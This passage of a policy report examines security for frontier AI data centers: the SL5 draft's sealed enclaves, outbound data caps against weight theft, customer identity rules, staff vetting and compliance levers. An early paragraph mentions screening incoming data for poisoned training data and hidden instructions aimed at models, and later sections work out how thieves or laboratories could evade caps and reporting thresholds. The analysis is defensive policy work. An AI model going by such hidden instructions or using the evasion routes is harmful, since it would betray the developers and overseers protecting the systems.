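The enclaves may run only software that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody may write and try out code inside them. This would frustrate researchers who are used to changing a few lines and immediately rerunning an experiment. The draft lets faster work continue elsewhere in the network. For example, a powerful model in the enclave could write a plan for an experiment and send out only that text. A less capable model outside could then write the code and run it on a machine with limited privileges.

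An isolated network blocks direct connections to attackers, but it still has to admit outside data that an attacker may have written. This data first enters a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Automatic tools screen it for poisoned training data and hidden instructions to the models, and staff review at least a sample of what the tools flag. The task force acknowledges that no known method reliably catches a skilled attacker's poisoned data. People can't read all the data either, because a terabyte of text contains roughly 170 billion words.

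### Chips that do not trust their own servers

An accelerator normally works under the control of a host, which is the server's main processor and its software. Anyone who takes over the host may be able to read the accelerator's memory. The SL5 draft requires accelerators in weight enclaves to protect themselves from the host. They must block the host's access to sensitive memory, encrypt the data they send one another, run only signed code and be able to prove their identity to other machines. They also need protection against someone who opens the chip.

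Current chips don't meet all these requirements. The task force notes that Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, which include the B200, still depend on a protected area in the host's processor for some of these functions, and that chip makers' security claims don't cover physical attacks. Even if a chip runs only signed code, an attacker who controls the host may be able to leak data by running several approved operations in a certain order, although each is harmless by itself.

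Chip companies have to include these features before they finalize a design. If a new accelerator takes three years to develop, one meant to run in early 2029 has to be in development by early 2026. A single data center owner has little influence over the design, because the few suppliers have many larger customers. Chip makers would have a much stronger reason to comply with a standard that all the big buyers adopted. A common standard may help most here, even without legal force.

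### The cap on outbound data

The draft also covers the case where an attacker has already taken control of a computer inside a weight enclave. Hardware at the enclave's boundary limits how much data can leave each second. The attacker can't raise this limit by changing software, and the weights are so large that sending them out would take a very long time.

One terabyte is 8 × 10^12 bits. At 1 gigabit (10^9 bits) per second, transferring a terabyte of weights out takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At 1 megabit (10^6 bits) per second, it takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. Text takes up far less space, at about 6 bytes per English word.

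| Cap | Time for a 1-terabyte model | Time for a 5-terabyte model | Words per second it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 11 hours | 21 million |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 4.6 days | 2.1 million |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 46 days | 210,000 |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 463 days | 21,000 |

A cap of 1 megabit per second is enough for 2,000 AI agents that each write 10 words a second. The task force suggests saving more bandwidth by sending only the model's final answer, without its intermediate reasoning. Images, video and large data files would reach the cap much faster.

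The draft would let each developer set its own cap to suit the size of its model and the attackers it expects. One possible guide is how long the weights stay valuable. If open-weight models trail by four months, or about 120 days, a thief using all of a 1-megabit-per-second connection would have a 1-terabyte model after 93 days, with about a month of its lead left. Making the theft last 120 days would require a cap of about 0.77 megabits per second. The developer would have to halve that cap if a thief could compress the weights to half their size without ruining the model.

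A real theft would probably take much longer, because a thief who used the full connection would block everyone else's work and be noticed. A thief who hid in ordinary traffic by using only 1 percent of a 1-megabit connection would need about 25 years.

The cap does little to protect anything smaller than the weights. A research idea that fits into a few lines of code would cross the boundary in a fraction of a second. A rival could also collect the model's answers and use them to train an imitation, a technique called distillation. In the 93 days it takes to leak a terabyte of weights, the same connection could carry 170 billion words of answers. However, the idea and the answers would only reach the rest of the isolated SL5 Network, so the thief would still have to get them past that network's outer boundary.

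A network cap also can't stop someone from carrying the weights out the door. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte. The vestibules and the two-person rule exist partly to prevent this, and weakening them would make the cap much less useful.

#### Training across several sites

The cap conflicts with the way some developers now train their models. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft connects data centers in different places with its own fiber to train one model across them almost in real time. In a common form of this training, the sites repeatedly exchange updates about as large as the model itself. A single exchange for a 1-terabyte model would take 93 days under a cap of 1 megabit per second.

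The draft's alternative is to carry updates between sites on encrypted drives, perhaps once a day. If a training step takes 10 seconds, a model goes through 8,640 steps a day, so one delivery would replace thousands of exchanges. A developer whose training method could not work with such infrequent updates would have to find enough power for the whole training run at one site. Developers would then face the same power shortage that led them to spread their training out.

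### What owners have to decide years ahead

The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Six months is enough only if the building and chips are already suitable. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the task force, writes in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that on the present course SL5 will probably arrive too late, after AI has begun to automate AI research.

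| Requirement | What adding it to a finished site would involve |
|---|---|
| Sealed walls, floor and ceiling | Emptying and closing the hall while builders work |
| Shielded racks | Replacing racks and reconnecting their cooling and cables |
| Vestibules and alarms | Rebuilding the entrances, if they have enough room |
| Self-protecting accelerators | Buying new chips |
| Outbound cap and encryption devices | Installing a few devices, then changing how researchers work |

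Suppose the building measures cost $200 million to include in a new site and $600 million to add later, counting months of lost use. An owner who sees more than a one-in-three chance of needing them would expect to save money by including them from the start. A developer of frontier models might well put the chance that high, but a property company that hasn't found a tenant yet, as at Paducah, probably wouldn't.

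A rule could address this difference by requiring large new sites to be ready for SL5 but not to operate at that level. The owner would leave space for vestibules, keep pipes and cables away from the future barrier and choose floors strong enough for shielded racks. Slow repairs, signed software and the outbound cap would apply only once the site hosted a sensitive model. This would cost much less than full SL5, but the owner would waste the money if the site never hosted such a model.

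The full standard would be hardest for small companies to afford. RAND warns that overly strict security requirements could keep small firms out of the market and harm American competitiveness. Many of the costs don't fall as sites get smaller. A 3-megawatt site needs two technicians on duty around the clock, just as a site several times its size does. Owners of small sites also have even less influence over chip makers than owners of larger ones.

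### Public services would need a weaker standard

A developer can't offer a model to the public from a network with no outside connections. Under the SL5 draft, it could use a protected model for its own research but would have to keep a second copy elsewhere to sell access. A thief would then go after the second copy, so spending heavily on an SL5 site makes little sense for a model that the same company also runs in ordinary data centers.

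The outbound cap has the same problem. Suppose a public service runs a million conversations at once and generates 10 words a second in each. It sends out about 60 megabytes of text a second, or 480 megabits. A cap high enough to allow this would also let someone copy out a 1-terabyte model in about 4.6 hours.

Spreading the service over 50 sites with separate caps would help a little. Each site would need only 9.6 megabits per second, so a thief at one of them would need almost 10 days to take the weights. But all 50 buildings would need guarding, and a thief who broke into every one could take a different piece of the weights from each and finish in 4.6 hours.

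The SL5 draft accepts this limit because it expects the most valuable models to justify their cost through use inside the company. The standard suits a model that a developer has not yet released or has decided not to release. A law that required SL5 for every frontier model would in effect forbid developers from offering those models to the public.

Public services therefore need a standard that allows outside connections. The secure inference sites that RAND designed allow some, but they are too restricted for general use. RAND also appears to be working on a less demanding standard, since NIST's workshop agenda lists a talk by RAND's Jair Aguirre called "RAND SL3 Standard".

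An SL3 standard would be designed to stop criminals, industrial spies and insiders, while the SL5 draft is designed to stop an attacker with a hundred times as many people and a thousand times the budget. RAND's SL3 benchmarks include regular sweeps, which an operator could carry out in an ordinary data center without rebuilding the walls.

SL3 would probably not stop a determined intelligence agency. For a model already on sale to the public, a government would have to decide whether to accept that risk or delay sales until a more secure way of serving customers exists. The risk would shrink as open-weight models caught up. An SL3 standard could raise security at many more sites than an SL5 standard could, including smaller ones that serve frontier models from rented space.

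### None of these documents is binding

No company currently has to follow any of these documents. The AI Action Plan states policy, and the Foundation for American Innovation only makes recommendations. NIST's draft is guidance for federal agencies, and organizations outside the government may use it voluntarily. ICD 705 governs rooms for secret intelligence, so it doesn't apply to a private company's model weights merely because the SL5 draft borrows from it.

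Under that draft, the company's chief security officer or site security manager would certify its Red Zones. The task force questions whether this self-certification would provide meaningful assurance compared with government approval.

A voluntary standard can become compulsory for particular companies. A customer could require it in a contract, and the Energy Department could write it into the lease for Savannah River before Amentum signs. Either would need a version with fixed requirements. Version 0.1 doesn't specify how strong the rack shielding must be, what the outbound cap is or which parts of ICD 705 apply, so a landlord and a tenant who both agreed to it could still disagree about what to build.

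## Vetting tenants, computing customers and staff

Walls and encryption do little against someone who already has permission to use a site. At an AI data center, three groups have that permission. Tenants rent space and bring their own machines. Computing customers rent someone else's machines, and most never visit the building. Staff and visitors enter the building or log in to run the systems.

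Vetting has different purposes for the three groups. Employers vet staff mainly to stop them from stealing or sabotaging a model. The proposed checks on computing customers are meant to stop them from using rented chips for cyberattacks or dangerous AI. A landlord has both concerns about a tenant, because the tenant sends its own people into the building and decides what its machines do.

| | Tenant | Computing customer | Staff and visitors |
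|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks | Operator of the building | Cloud firm or reseller | Employer, or whoever controls the door |
| Main questions | Who owns and finances the company, what will it install, will it resell computing? | Who and where is the customer, who owns it, will it train a large model? | Identity, criminal record, finances, foreign contacts |
| Record | Lease, ownership papers, list of people it may send in | Identity documents, payments, login addresses | Disclosure form, interview notes, access log |
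| Reason to refuse | Sanctioned owner; any others in the lease terms | Sanctions, or an identity the provider can't verify | Sanctions, or signs that someone could pressure or recruit the person |
| Reason to report | Change of owner, if the lease requires it | Large AI training by a foreign customer, under a proposed rule | Suspicious contacts or behavior |

Sanctions law already bars every American landlord, cloud firm and employer from doing business with people or companies on the Treasury Department's main list, or with companies at least half owned by listed people.

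An ordinary landlord mostly decides for itself which tenants to reject, and its usual concern is whether they can pay. The government can ask for more when it is the landlord, as the Energy Department does by limiting foreign ownership at Oak Ridge. A private landlord could write similar limits into a lease. Asking about a tenant's purpose helps less, because a landlord that sees only the power meter can't check the answer, and the tenant may change its plans after signing. A clause requiring the tenant to tell the landlord if it gets a new owner or starts reselling would stay useful for the whole lease.

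### The Commerce Department's customer-identification rule

The most detailed American plan for checking computing customers is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The rule, which the Commerce Department proposed on January 29, 2024, would require American cloud firms to verify the identity of foreign customers who rent servers to run their own software ("infrastructure as a service").

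The proposal combines orders from two presidents. President Trump's order of January 19, 2021 dealt with foreign hackers who rent American servers, attack from them and quickly move to new ones. President Biden's order of October 30, 2023 added foreign customers who train large AI models that could help with hacking.

A cloud firm would have to run a customer identification program, which would involve checking documents when a foreign person opened an account, storing the records securely and limiting who else could see them. Under the 2021 order, those records should include the customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, phone number and the internet addresses used to log in. The check would extend to beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a customer, according to *Trade Compliance Flash*, a summary by the law firm Miller Chevalier. Most cloud firms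 would have to ask for much more than they did before. When Commerce consulted the industry in 2021, commenters said that providers normally required an email address and a payment method but had no common set of questions.

After an investigation, Commerce could also order cloud firms to refuse or restrict certain accounts. It could act against a foreign person with a pattern of using or reselling American computing for cyberattacks, or against customers from a country where many people did so.

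A cloud firm that knew a deal could let a foreign customer train a large AI model that could be used for malicious hacking would have to report the training run and the customer's identity to Commerce. The report alone would not stop the training. Commerce would set the technical criteria for which models the rule covers and update them as the technology changed.

Cloud firms often can't tell what a customer's model will be able to do. i2Coalition, the trade group for companies that run the internet's infrastructure, argued in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that cloud firms should be able to rely on customers' own certifications about their models. Certification would cost little, and a false certificate could help prosecutors if the customer were within reach of American courts, but a hostile laboratory abroad would have little reason not to sign a false one.

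The rule never took effect in the form Commerce proposed. AGORA, a database of AI policy, lists it as a proposal in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which is based on a copy from March 2025. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the original basis for the reports on AI training. Trump's own 2021 order still supports the identity checks, so Commerce could finalize those without a new law.

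### Which customers to check

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued for checking customers. They took the idea from banks, which must verify who their clients are. A cloud firm can limit how much computing a customer gets and cut the customer off at any time, while a chip seller loses most of its control once the chip ships.

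Egan and Heim wanted the duty to apply only above a threshold of computing, which the government would keep adjusting with help from industry. Cloud firms would keep records on customers above the threshold and report any that posed a high risk. If the threshold were 10^26 operations, the figure in Biden's order, a training run would have to cost about $56 million to reach it. That assumes about 28 million accelerator-hours at $2 an hour, with each accelerator completing 10^15 useful operations per second. A threshold one hundred times lower would still exempt anyone who spent less than about $560,000 on a run.

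Commerce's identity check has no such threshold, so a student abroad who rents one server for an afternoon would have to prove who she is. Checking everyone makes some sense against hackers, who may need only one cheap server, but it would be a wasteful way to find frontier AI developers. Commenters expected substantial costs, and Commerce responded by letting each cloud firm's identity-check program vary with the firm's size and risk. It also proposed to exempt firms that could show they followed good practices for preventing abuse. A rule aimed only at AI training could reduce the burden further by requiring ownership papers only from customers that rent thousands of accelerators.

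#### What a cloud firm can learn without reading customers' data

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, gives cloud firms four roles in AI regulation: securing their infrastructure, keeping records, verifying what customers do and acting against violations. Commerce's proposal covers the record keeping and some of the enforcement, but it would not require cloud firms to verify what customers are running.

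Heim and his coauthors argue that much of this verification is possible without looking at a customer's data or code. A cloud firm already knows how many accelerators a customer rents and for how long, because it uses those figures for billing. From these and other technical measurements, it can estimate how much computing a job has used and whether it is large-scale training or inference. Training tends to keep thousands of chips busy together for weeks, while the load from inference rises and falls with users' requests.

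This would reduce the privacy problem but would not show what the customer is using the chips for. A model that designs medicines and one that writes attack code could use the same number of chips for the same length of time. To tell them apart, someone would have to test the model or see the customer's plans, and the customer has good commercial reasons to keep both from its cloud provider.

The identity records also pose a privacy risk. A collection of names, payment details and login addresses is worth stealing, and the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives European customers rights over such data. Commerce said it had tried to make the rule consistent with foreign privacy law, reasoning that the information is either not protected by that law or exempt from it. European regulators and courts might disagree, which could leave cloud firms with conflicting legal duties.

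### The Remote Access Security Act

American export law controls chips when someone ships or transfers them, but a company in Beijing can rent a chip in Virginia and use it over the internet without moving it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would let the Commerce Department regulate that use as well.

The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item under American jurisdiction from another location through a network. It applies only if the commerce secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Careless access would count as well as deliberate access, but the bill does not lower the standard of intent for criminal cases.

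The bill would not by itself require any cloud firm to check its customers. Commerce would first have to write regulations, such as one requiring a license to rent certain chips to users in certain countries. To follow such a rule, a cloud firm would in practice have to check who its customers were and where they were located. Commerce would have to inform one committee in each chamber of Congress of planned regulations, but it would not need the committees' approval.

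The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*. In August, PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* still listed it in the Senate Banking Committee. A Senate version introduced in December 2025 went to the same committee, according to WTFVote's *Remote Access Security Act*.

Some limits apply even without the bill. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned cloud firms that they may need a license if they know a customer based in China will use advanced chips to train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Export law treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge. But a cloud firm that sells through a reseller may honestly not know who is using its chips.

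### What each company in a chain of resale can know

Suppose a landlord in Virginia rents 12 megawatts of space to an American cloud firm, which installs 8,000 accelerators. The cloud firm rents all of them for 60 days to a reseller in Singapore. The reseller's only customer for them is a laboratory in a third country.

| Company | What it can know | What it can't know by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | The cloud firm's owners and finances, the power it draws, who enters its cage | That the reseller and laboratory exist |
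| Cloud firm | The reseller's identity and payments, how many accelerators are busy, probably whether they are training a model | The laboratory's name, owners and purpose |
| Reseller | The laboratory's name, payments and stated purpose | Whether the stated purpose and ownership are true |
| Laboratory | Its own model, data and plans | Perhaps which building holds its model and who guards it |

A data center's landlord and the AI laboratory whose model runs there may never hear of each other. In that case, the people who could inspect the machines don't know whose model is on them, and the laboratory may not know enough about the building to judge its security.

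Commerce's rule would require the cloud firm to verify the reseller and make the reseller verify the laboratory. If the laboratory trained a model large enough to be covered, the reseller would have to report this to the cloud firm, which would forward the report to Commerce. A reseller that refused to comply would lose access to the cloud firm's computing. The landlord would probably have no duty under the rule, because it rents out space and power and doesn't provide computing.

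A second reseller would weaken this arrangement. The proposal defines a foreign reseller as a foreign person with an account at an American cloud firm who resells the computing to a third party. If the Singapore company sold to another reseller, which then sold to the laboratory, the second reseller would fall outside this definition because it would have no account with the American firm. The Singapore company would have to identify the second reseller but apparently not the laboratory. A regulator could prevent this by requiring each reseller to impose the same duty on the next.

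The laboratory could also stay below a reporting threshold by changing suppliers. In 60 days, 8,000 accelerators complete about 4 × 10^25 operations, well under the threshold of 10^26. The laboratory could then copy its partly trained model to a second cloud firm for another 60 days of training, then to a third. The total would pass 10^26, but each firm would have seen only a third of the work. Commerce could add up the parts only if cloud firms reported smaller jobs and it could tell that the three customers were the same laboratory.

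#### Shell companies

A shell company is a firm with no real business that hides who is behind a purchase. Some commenters told Commerce in 2021 that skilled attackers would get around any identity check. Ownership rules also have known gaps. If a cloud firm had to identify only those who own at least 25 percent of a customer company, five partners with 20 percent each would all stay hidden, unless the rule also covered anyone who controlled the company in other ways.

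This objection is stronger for hackers than for AI laboratories. A hacker can rent one server with a stolen card. Renting 8,000 accelerators for 60 days costs about $23 million at $2 an hour each, and a new company with no staff, products or history would attract attention if it tried to spend that much. Cloud firms can therefore best afford thorough checks on large customers, which are the ones that matter most for AI training. A capable state could still build a convincing company over several years, so checking documents alone would not stop it.

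#### Customers who go abroad

Commenters also warned that foreign customers might leave for cloud firms based outside the United States. Commerce's 2024 proposal would give them some reason to leave, because it applies only to American providers and their resellers. The Remote Access Security Act could reduce this effect, because American jurisdiction covers many advanced chips even in data centers abroad. The act wouldn't cover data centers that use chips outside that jurisdiction, such as those China designs and makes itself.

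How many customers would leave probably depends on how burdensome the checks are. A frontier developer that needs tens of thousands of the best chips has few places to go, while a customer who needs a single server has hundreds. Setting a high threshold for the checks would therefore reduce both the number of customers who leave and the paperwork. Egan and Heim also wanted other countries to adopt matching rules, which would leave fewer places to avoid the checks.

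### Five levels of staff vetting in the SL5 draft

Customer checks don't cover employees who already have access to the weights. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels, based on its access to the most sensitive models and the systems that protect them. Under the standard, everyone fills in a long disclosure form modeled on the SF-86, the questionnaire that the US government uses for national security jobs. Checks, monitoring and duties increase with the level.

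| Level | Checks and monitoring | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1, ordinary company access | Baseline checks, repeated every 18 months; periodic criminal checks and account audits | Confidentiality agreement, consent to monitoring |
| SenL-2 | As above, repeated somewhat more often | Same as SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Deeper checks and closer monitoring | Report foreign contacts, accept limits on second jobs |
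| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and references | Report travel, accept two-person approval |
| SenL-5, custodians of model weights | Interviews, intensive monitoring, new checks every 13 months | Special custodian rules, limits on work after leaving |

The two-person rule applies to commands as well as physical access to rooms. The draft calls for two people to approve critical operations on protected models, and at least one of them must be a SenL-5 custodian if the operation involves the weights. A developer can enforce two-person approval by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person's part works alone.

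If two of a company's 200 custodians secretly work for a foreign state and the company pairs custodians at random, the chance that a given pair consists of both spies is about 1 in 20,000. The protection mostly disappears if the two can choose when they work together, which is one reason NIST's guidance on this control suggests rotating the duty. The second person must also understand the request, because someone who approves everything a colleague asks for adds very little protection.

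The levels don't fit well with the draft's rules for Red Zones, where even researchers at SenL-4 would need an escort to reach their computers. A developer with 300 researchers on the network would have to either hire escorts or put all the researchers through the strictest vetting, SenL-5, which the draft describes as a level for weight custodians. With one escort for every five researchers, it would need 60 escorts at a time.

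#### What private vetting can't find

The task force calls its levels the strongest feasible private version of a government clearance, but it doubts that they are strong enough against a capable state. A company can use only sources lawfully open to it, so it can interview references and search court records but can't search intelligence files to see whether a reference works for a foreign agency. A spy whose agency had prepared him well could have a clean record and excellent references.

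State law sets further limits. The task force lists California and Illinois as places where monitoring may be hard. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that a California employer that has an outside firm prepare an investigative report on a candidate must disclose the inquiry, get written permission and offer the candidate a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company should not share a counterintelligence assessment with the person it concerns.

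The same law, however, protects candidates from false or outdated reports. Without that protection, someone whom no foreign agency has ever approached could lose a job because of mistaken identity and have no way to learn why. Just Security suggests overriding only the relevant procedures, and only for defined sensitive jobs. Most applicants would keep their rights, but the few affected would still need another way to correct mistakes, such as an independent reviewer who could see the secret evidence.

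### Vetting by nationality

Excluding foreign staff would be simpler than vetting them, but it would sharply reduce the available talent. Just Security cites an estimate that as of July 2023 roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. Many of them may now be American citizens, whom a nationality rule would not exclude. Federal law also limits when employers can reject people for their national origin or citizenship.

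Some existing rules depend on nationality. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country, so a developer may need a license before a foreign employee can see it. AI complicates this because a model can produce controlled information on request, for example during a test of its knowledge of weapons. Companies in other industries log who opens stored files, but Just Security recommends that AI developers instead log staff prompts to internal models and the models' outputs.

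A nationality rule can be disruptive when a company has no way to apply it. On June 12, 2026, Commerce told Anthropic it needed a license to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had no way to screen users by nationality, so it suspended access for everyone and also cut off its own foreign employees. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30. Better customer records might have let Anthropic keep serving Americans, but they would not have helped its foreign customers and staff.

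Just Security favors judging people by their conduct and contacts. It cites an arms export rule under which nationality alone does not rule out access, and employers instead look for regular travel to certain countries, business ties there, or continuing contact with their agents or nationals. This is fairer than a ban based on nationality and more useful against spies, since a citizen can also work for a foreign state. But it would still affect some groups more than others. A researcher who visits her parents in Shanghai every year would show both regular travel and continuing contact, as would most researchers with family in China. An employer would need a trained interviewer to assess what those contacts could lead her to do.

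### Government background checks for private staff

The task force mentions that the government could help through classified contracts, information sharing and new legal powers. Classified contracts would give some staff access to ordinary security clearances. But RAND explains that an applicant needs a federal agency as sponsor and a job that requires classified information. Model weights are not classified merely because they are valuable, so the employees who look after a developer's weights would not qualify through that work alone. Clearances also normally require American citizenship.

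Nevo proposes a new screening process for AI staff with access to sensitive systems. CISA would develop it with the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which runs most federal background checks. He accepts that this may need exceptions to employment law and points to nuclear regulation as a precedent. Private nuclear plants must fingerprint anyone who wants unescorted access and send the prints to the FBI for a criminal-history check, even if that person never sees classified information. A similar law could cover the custodians of the most capable models without classifying the weights. A criminal-history check would not reveal most spies, though, so the process would also need to draw on intelligence about foreign recruitment.

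Government vetting sometimes fails. Edward Snowden held a top-secret clearance when he copied files from the National Security Agency in 2013, and the agency responded by extending two-person controls to its system administrators. A developer would still need its own two-person rule even if all its staff had passed a federal check.

The most recent federal step, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), was signed about a week before the letter to Anthropic. It gave defense, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to form voluntary security partnerships with companies, which may include help with vetting staff. Agencies could keep the sensitive evidence and send the company only a recommendation. According to Just Security, this would ease the conflict with California law. The memorandum creates no legal rights against the government, so an employee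 who lost access on an agency's advice could not use it to demand the evidence or an appeal.

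## Certification, inspection and penalties

Security standards and vetting rules protect a model only if companies follow them, so someone has to check compliance. The SL5 draft would leave this to the company's own security officers. Governments use stricter arrangements in other industries, and a few of those already apply to some data centers. These arrangements differ in who checks, what power the checker has and what a company loses if it fails the check.

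### Five kinds of assurance

In self-attestation, a company states that it meets a standard, and no outside inspection is required. A developer's claim to be "at SL3" is self-attestation unless an outsider has confirmed it.

In a third-party audit, an outside firm examines the site and reports what it finds. The auditor can't make the company fix even serious failures.

Certification is a formal finding by an authorized body that a facility meets a stated standard. It is usually valid for a fixed number of years. The body can refuse or withdraw the certificate, so a customer or insurer can rely on it without reading a long report.

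In government accreditation, an official approves a facility or computer system for a particular government use and accepts the remaining risk. A room built to ICD 705 needs this approval before anyone may handle secret intelligence in it. "Accreditation" can also mean the approval of certifying bodies, which is a separate step.

Singapore's new law requires a license to operate a large data center. An owner that operates one without a license breaks the law even if it wants nothing from the government.

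A government license doesn't guarantee a more thorough inspection than private certification, since a regulator could grant one after only reading an application, while a private auditor could try to break into the building. A rule therefore has to specify how the inspector tests the site as well as who signs the result. American nuclear plants need a license and must also undergo a demanding test, a mock attack that the regulator stages at each plant at least once every three years.

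### Five legal levers

A government can attach any of these checks to something a company wants, or it can impose the check by law.

| Lever | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses | Who inspects | What failure costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public contract | Companies that sell to the government | Other companies, and often the seller's commercial sites | Approved assessors or the buying agency | The contract, and damages for false claims |
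| Export license | Foreign sites that want American chips | Sites in the United States | The Commerce Department | Access to chips, and fines |
| Lease or permit | Users of public land, or builders who need the permit | Owners who already have land and permits | The agency that grants it | The lease or permit |
| Tax relief | Companies with profits to tax | Companies that make losses or can do without the relief | A certifier and the tax authority | The tax saved |
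| Direct statute | Every site above the threshold | Sites below it or abroad | A regulator | Fines or an order to stop |

#### Public contracts

The Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) sets three levels of assessment for suppliers that handle sensitive but unclassified information. At Level 1, suppliers assess themselves every year against 15 basic requirements. Level 2 has 110 requirements, and most suppliers at this level need a certificate from an outside assessor every three years. At Level 3, a government team checks 24 further requirements meant to protect against state hackers.

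Level 3, the top level, adds 24 requirements, none of which concerns physical security. The six physical security rules come from Level 2 and include escorting visitors and keeping a log of who enters. The department is scheduled to start including outside assessments in new contracts in November 2026 and to make Level 3 routine a year later.

FedRAMP, the federal program for approving cloud services, requires more. Its High baseline has 410 controls from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, including controls on doors, visitors, emergency power and fire protection. An independent assessor tests the service, and an agency official then decides whether to accredit it. In 2025 the program began a redesign called 20x, which replaces much of the written evidence with automated checks. Software can confirm that a server encrypts its drives, but a person still has to inspect physical safeguards such as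 fences.

Australia's Hosting Certification Framework, introduced in 2021, uses contracts to control who owns the data centers of companies that host sensitive government data. At the higher of its two certification levels, the government can set conditions on ownership and control. At the lower level, the host accepts safeguards such as financial penalties if a change of owner forces the government to move its data. An American security certificate that ignored ownership could stay valid after a hostile buyer acquired the data center.

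Frontier developers do hold government contracts. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. But a company can meet a government standard at one site without applying it at others. Amazon and Microsoft already run separate cloud regions for government customers. If a developer did the same with a frontier model, a thief could copy the weights from a commercial site that had never been inspected. A contract meant to protect the weights would have to cover every site that holds them.

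Congress has started to add AI security requirements to defense contracts. Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Defense Department to develop physical and cybersecurity requirements for the AI systems it buys, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* explains that the rules will apply to companies that contract with the department to develop, deploy, store or host AI. The department must weigh the added security against any slowdown in AI development.

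The act sets a deadline of June 16, 2026 for a status report to Congress, but none for the requirements themselves. CMMC took almost six years to get from a defense act to a contract clause. At that pace, the AI requirements would reach contracts in late 2031, well after the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029 for developers to be ready.

The next defense act may add little. The House version, which passed 219 to 206 in July 2026, would create a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the department, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared that version with one from a Senate committee.

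Existing contracts could make a NIST standard binding without new legislation. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* notes that SP 800-53 is formally only a catalogue of security controls, but federal purchasing rules and FedRAMP require contractors to follow it. NIST's draft on AI data centers could become binding in the same way once it is final.

A contractor that breaks these terms can lose the contract. If it claimed payment while falsely stating that it complied, the Justice Department can also sue under the False Claims Act for three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim.

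#### Export licenses

Export law gives the United States considerable power over data centers abroad because American companies design most of the best AI chips. In 2024 the Commerce Department opened its "validated end-user" program to foreign data centers. An approved site could receive advanced chips without a separate license for each shipment. To qualify, it had to describe its customers and its physical and digital security, and let American officials inspect it.

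The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 went much further, splitting the program into one status for companies from the United States and close allies and another for companies from most other countries. Both statuses carried security requirements based on FedRAMP High, including rules for buildings and staff. Many sites without either status would have competed for the limited supply of chips allotted to their country, so their owners had a strong reason to accept inspection.

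Companies never had to comply with the diffusion rule, because Commerce announced on May 13, 2025, two days before the main requirements took effect, that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. This left the data center program in doubt, since the rule had rewritten it. Commerce promised a replacement but had not issued one with comparable security terms by early 2026. Instead, it had approved individual deals. In November 2025, for example, it allowed G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

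Individual deals let officials set terms for a particular site and buyer. But a company planning a data center can't read those terms in advance, and the next buyer may negotiate weaker ones.

A civil fine for an export violation can reach about $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, so a transaction involving 10,000 accelerators at $30,000 each could bring a fine of up to $600 million. Detection is weaker than the penalties, since the Commerce Department had only about a dozen export control officers posted abroad in 2025. The larger gap is domestic, because an American company that installs American chips in Virginia needs no export license.

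#### Leases, permits and tax relief

A federal agency that leases out land can require inspections in the lease, but Trump's order on federal land set no security standard. Picon (2026) reports in *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* that the House defense spending bill would require scrutiny of data centers proposed for military bases. Scrutiny before a lease is signed would help only if it led to terms that the Army could enforce afterwards.

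Ending the lease is too severe a penalty for most failures. If an inspector found a broken sensor at a site worth billions of dollars, the Army would be very unlikely to evict the company, and the company would know that. A lease also needs smaller penalties, such as higher rent until the company fixes the fault or a deposit it can forfeit.

Governments could use permits to enforce security rules at data centers on private land, but each permit has its own legal purpose. An environmental agency, for example, can usually refuse an air permit because of pollution but not because of poor staff vetting. A legislature would have to create a security permit or add security requirements to an existing one. Builders need most permits only once, so the new law would also have to require later inspections.

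Tax law could reward security every time a company buys equipment. Warner's S.5054, an environmental bill, offers a model. According to King & Spalding, it would deny a tax break called bonus depreciation to AI data centers that lack a high rating from LEED (a private green building program) or an approved equivalent. Congress could make the tax break depend on a security certificate in the same way.

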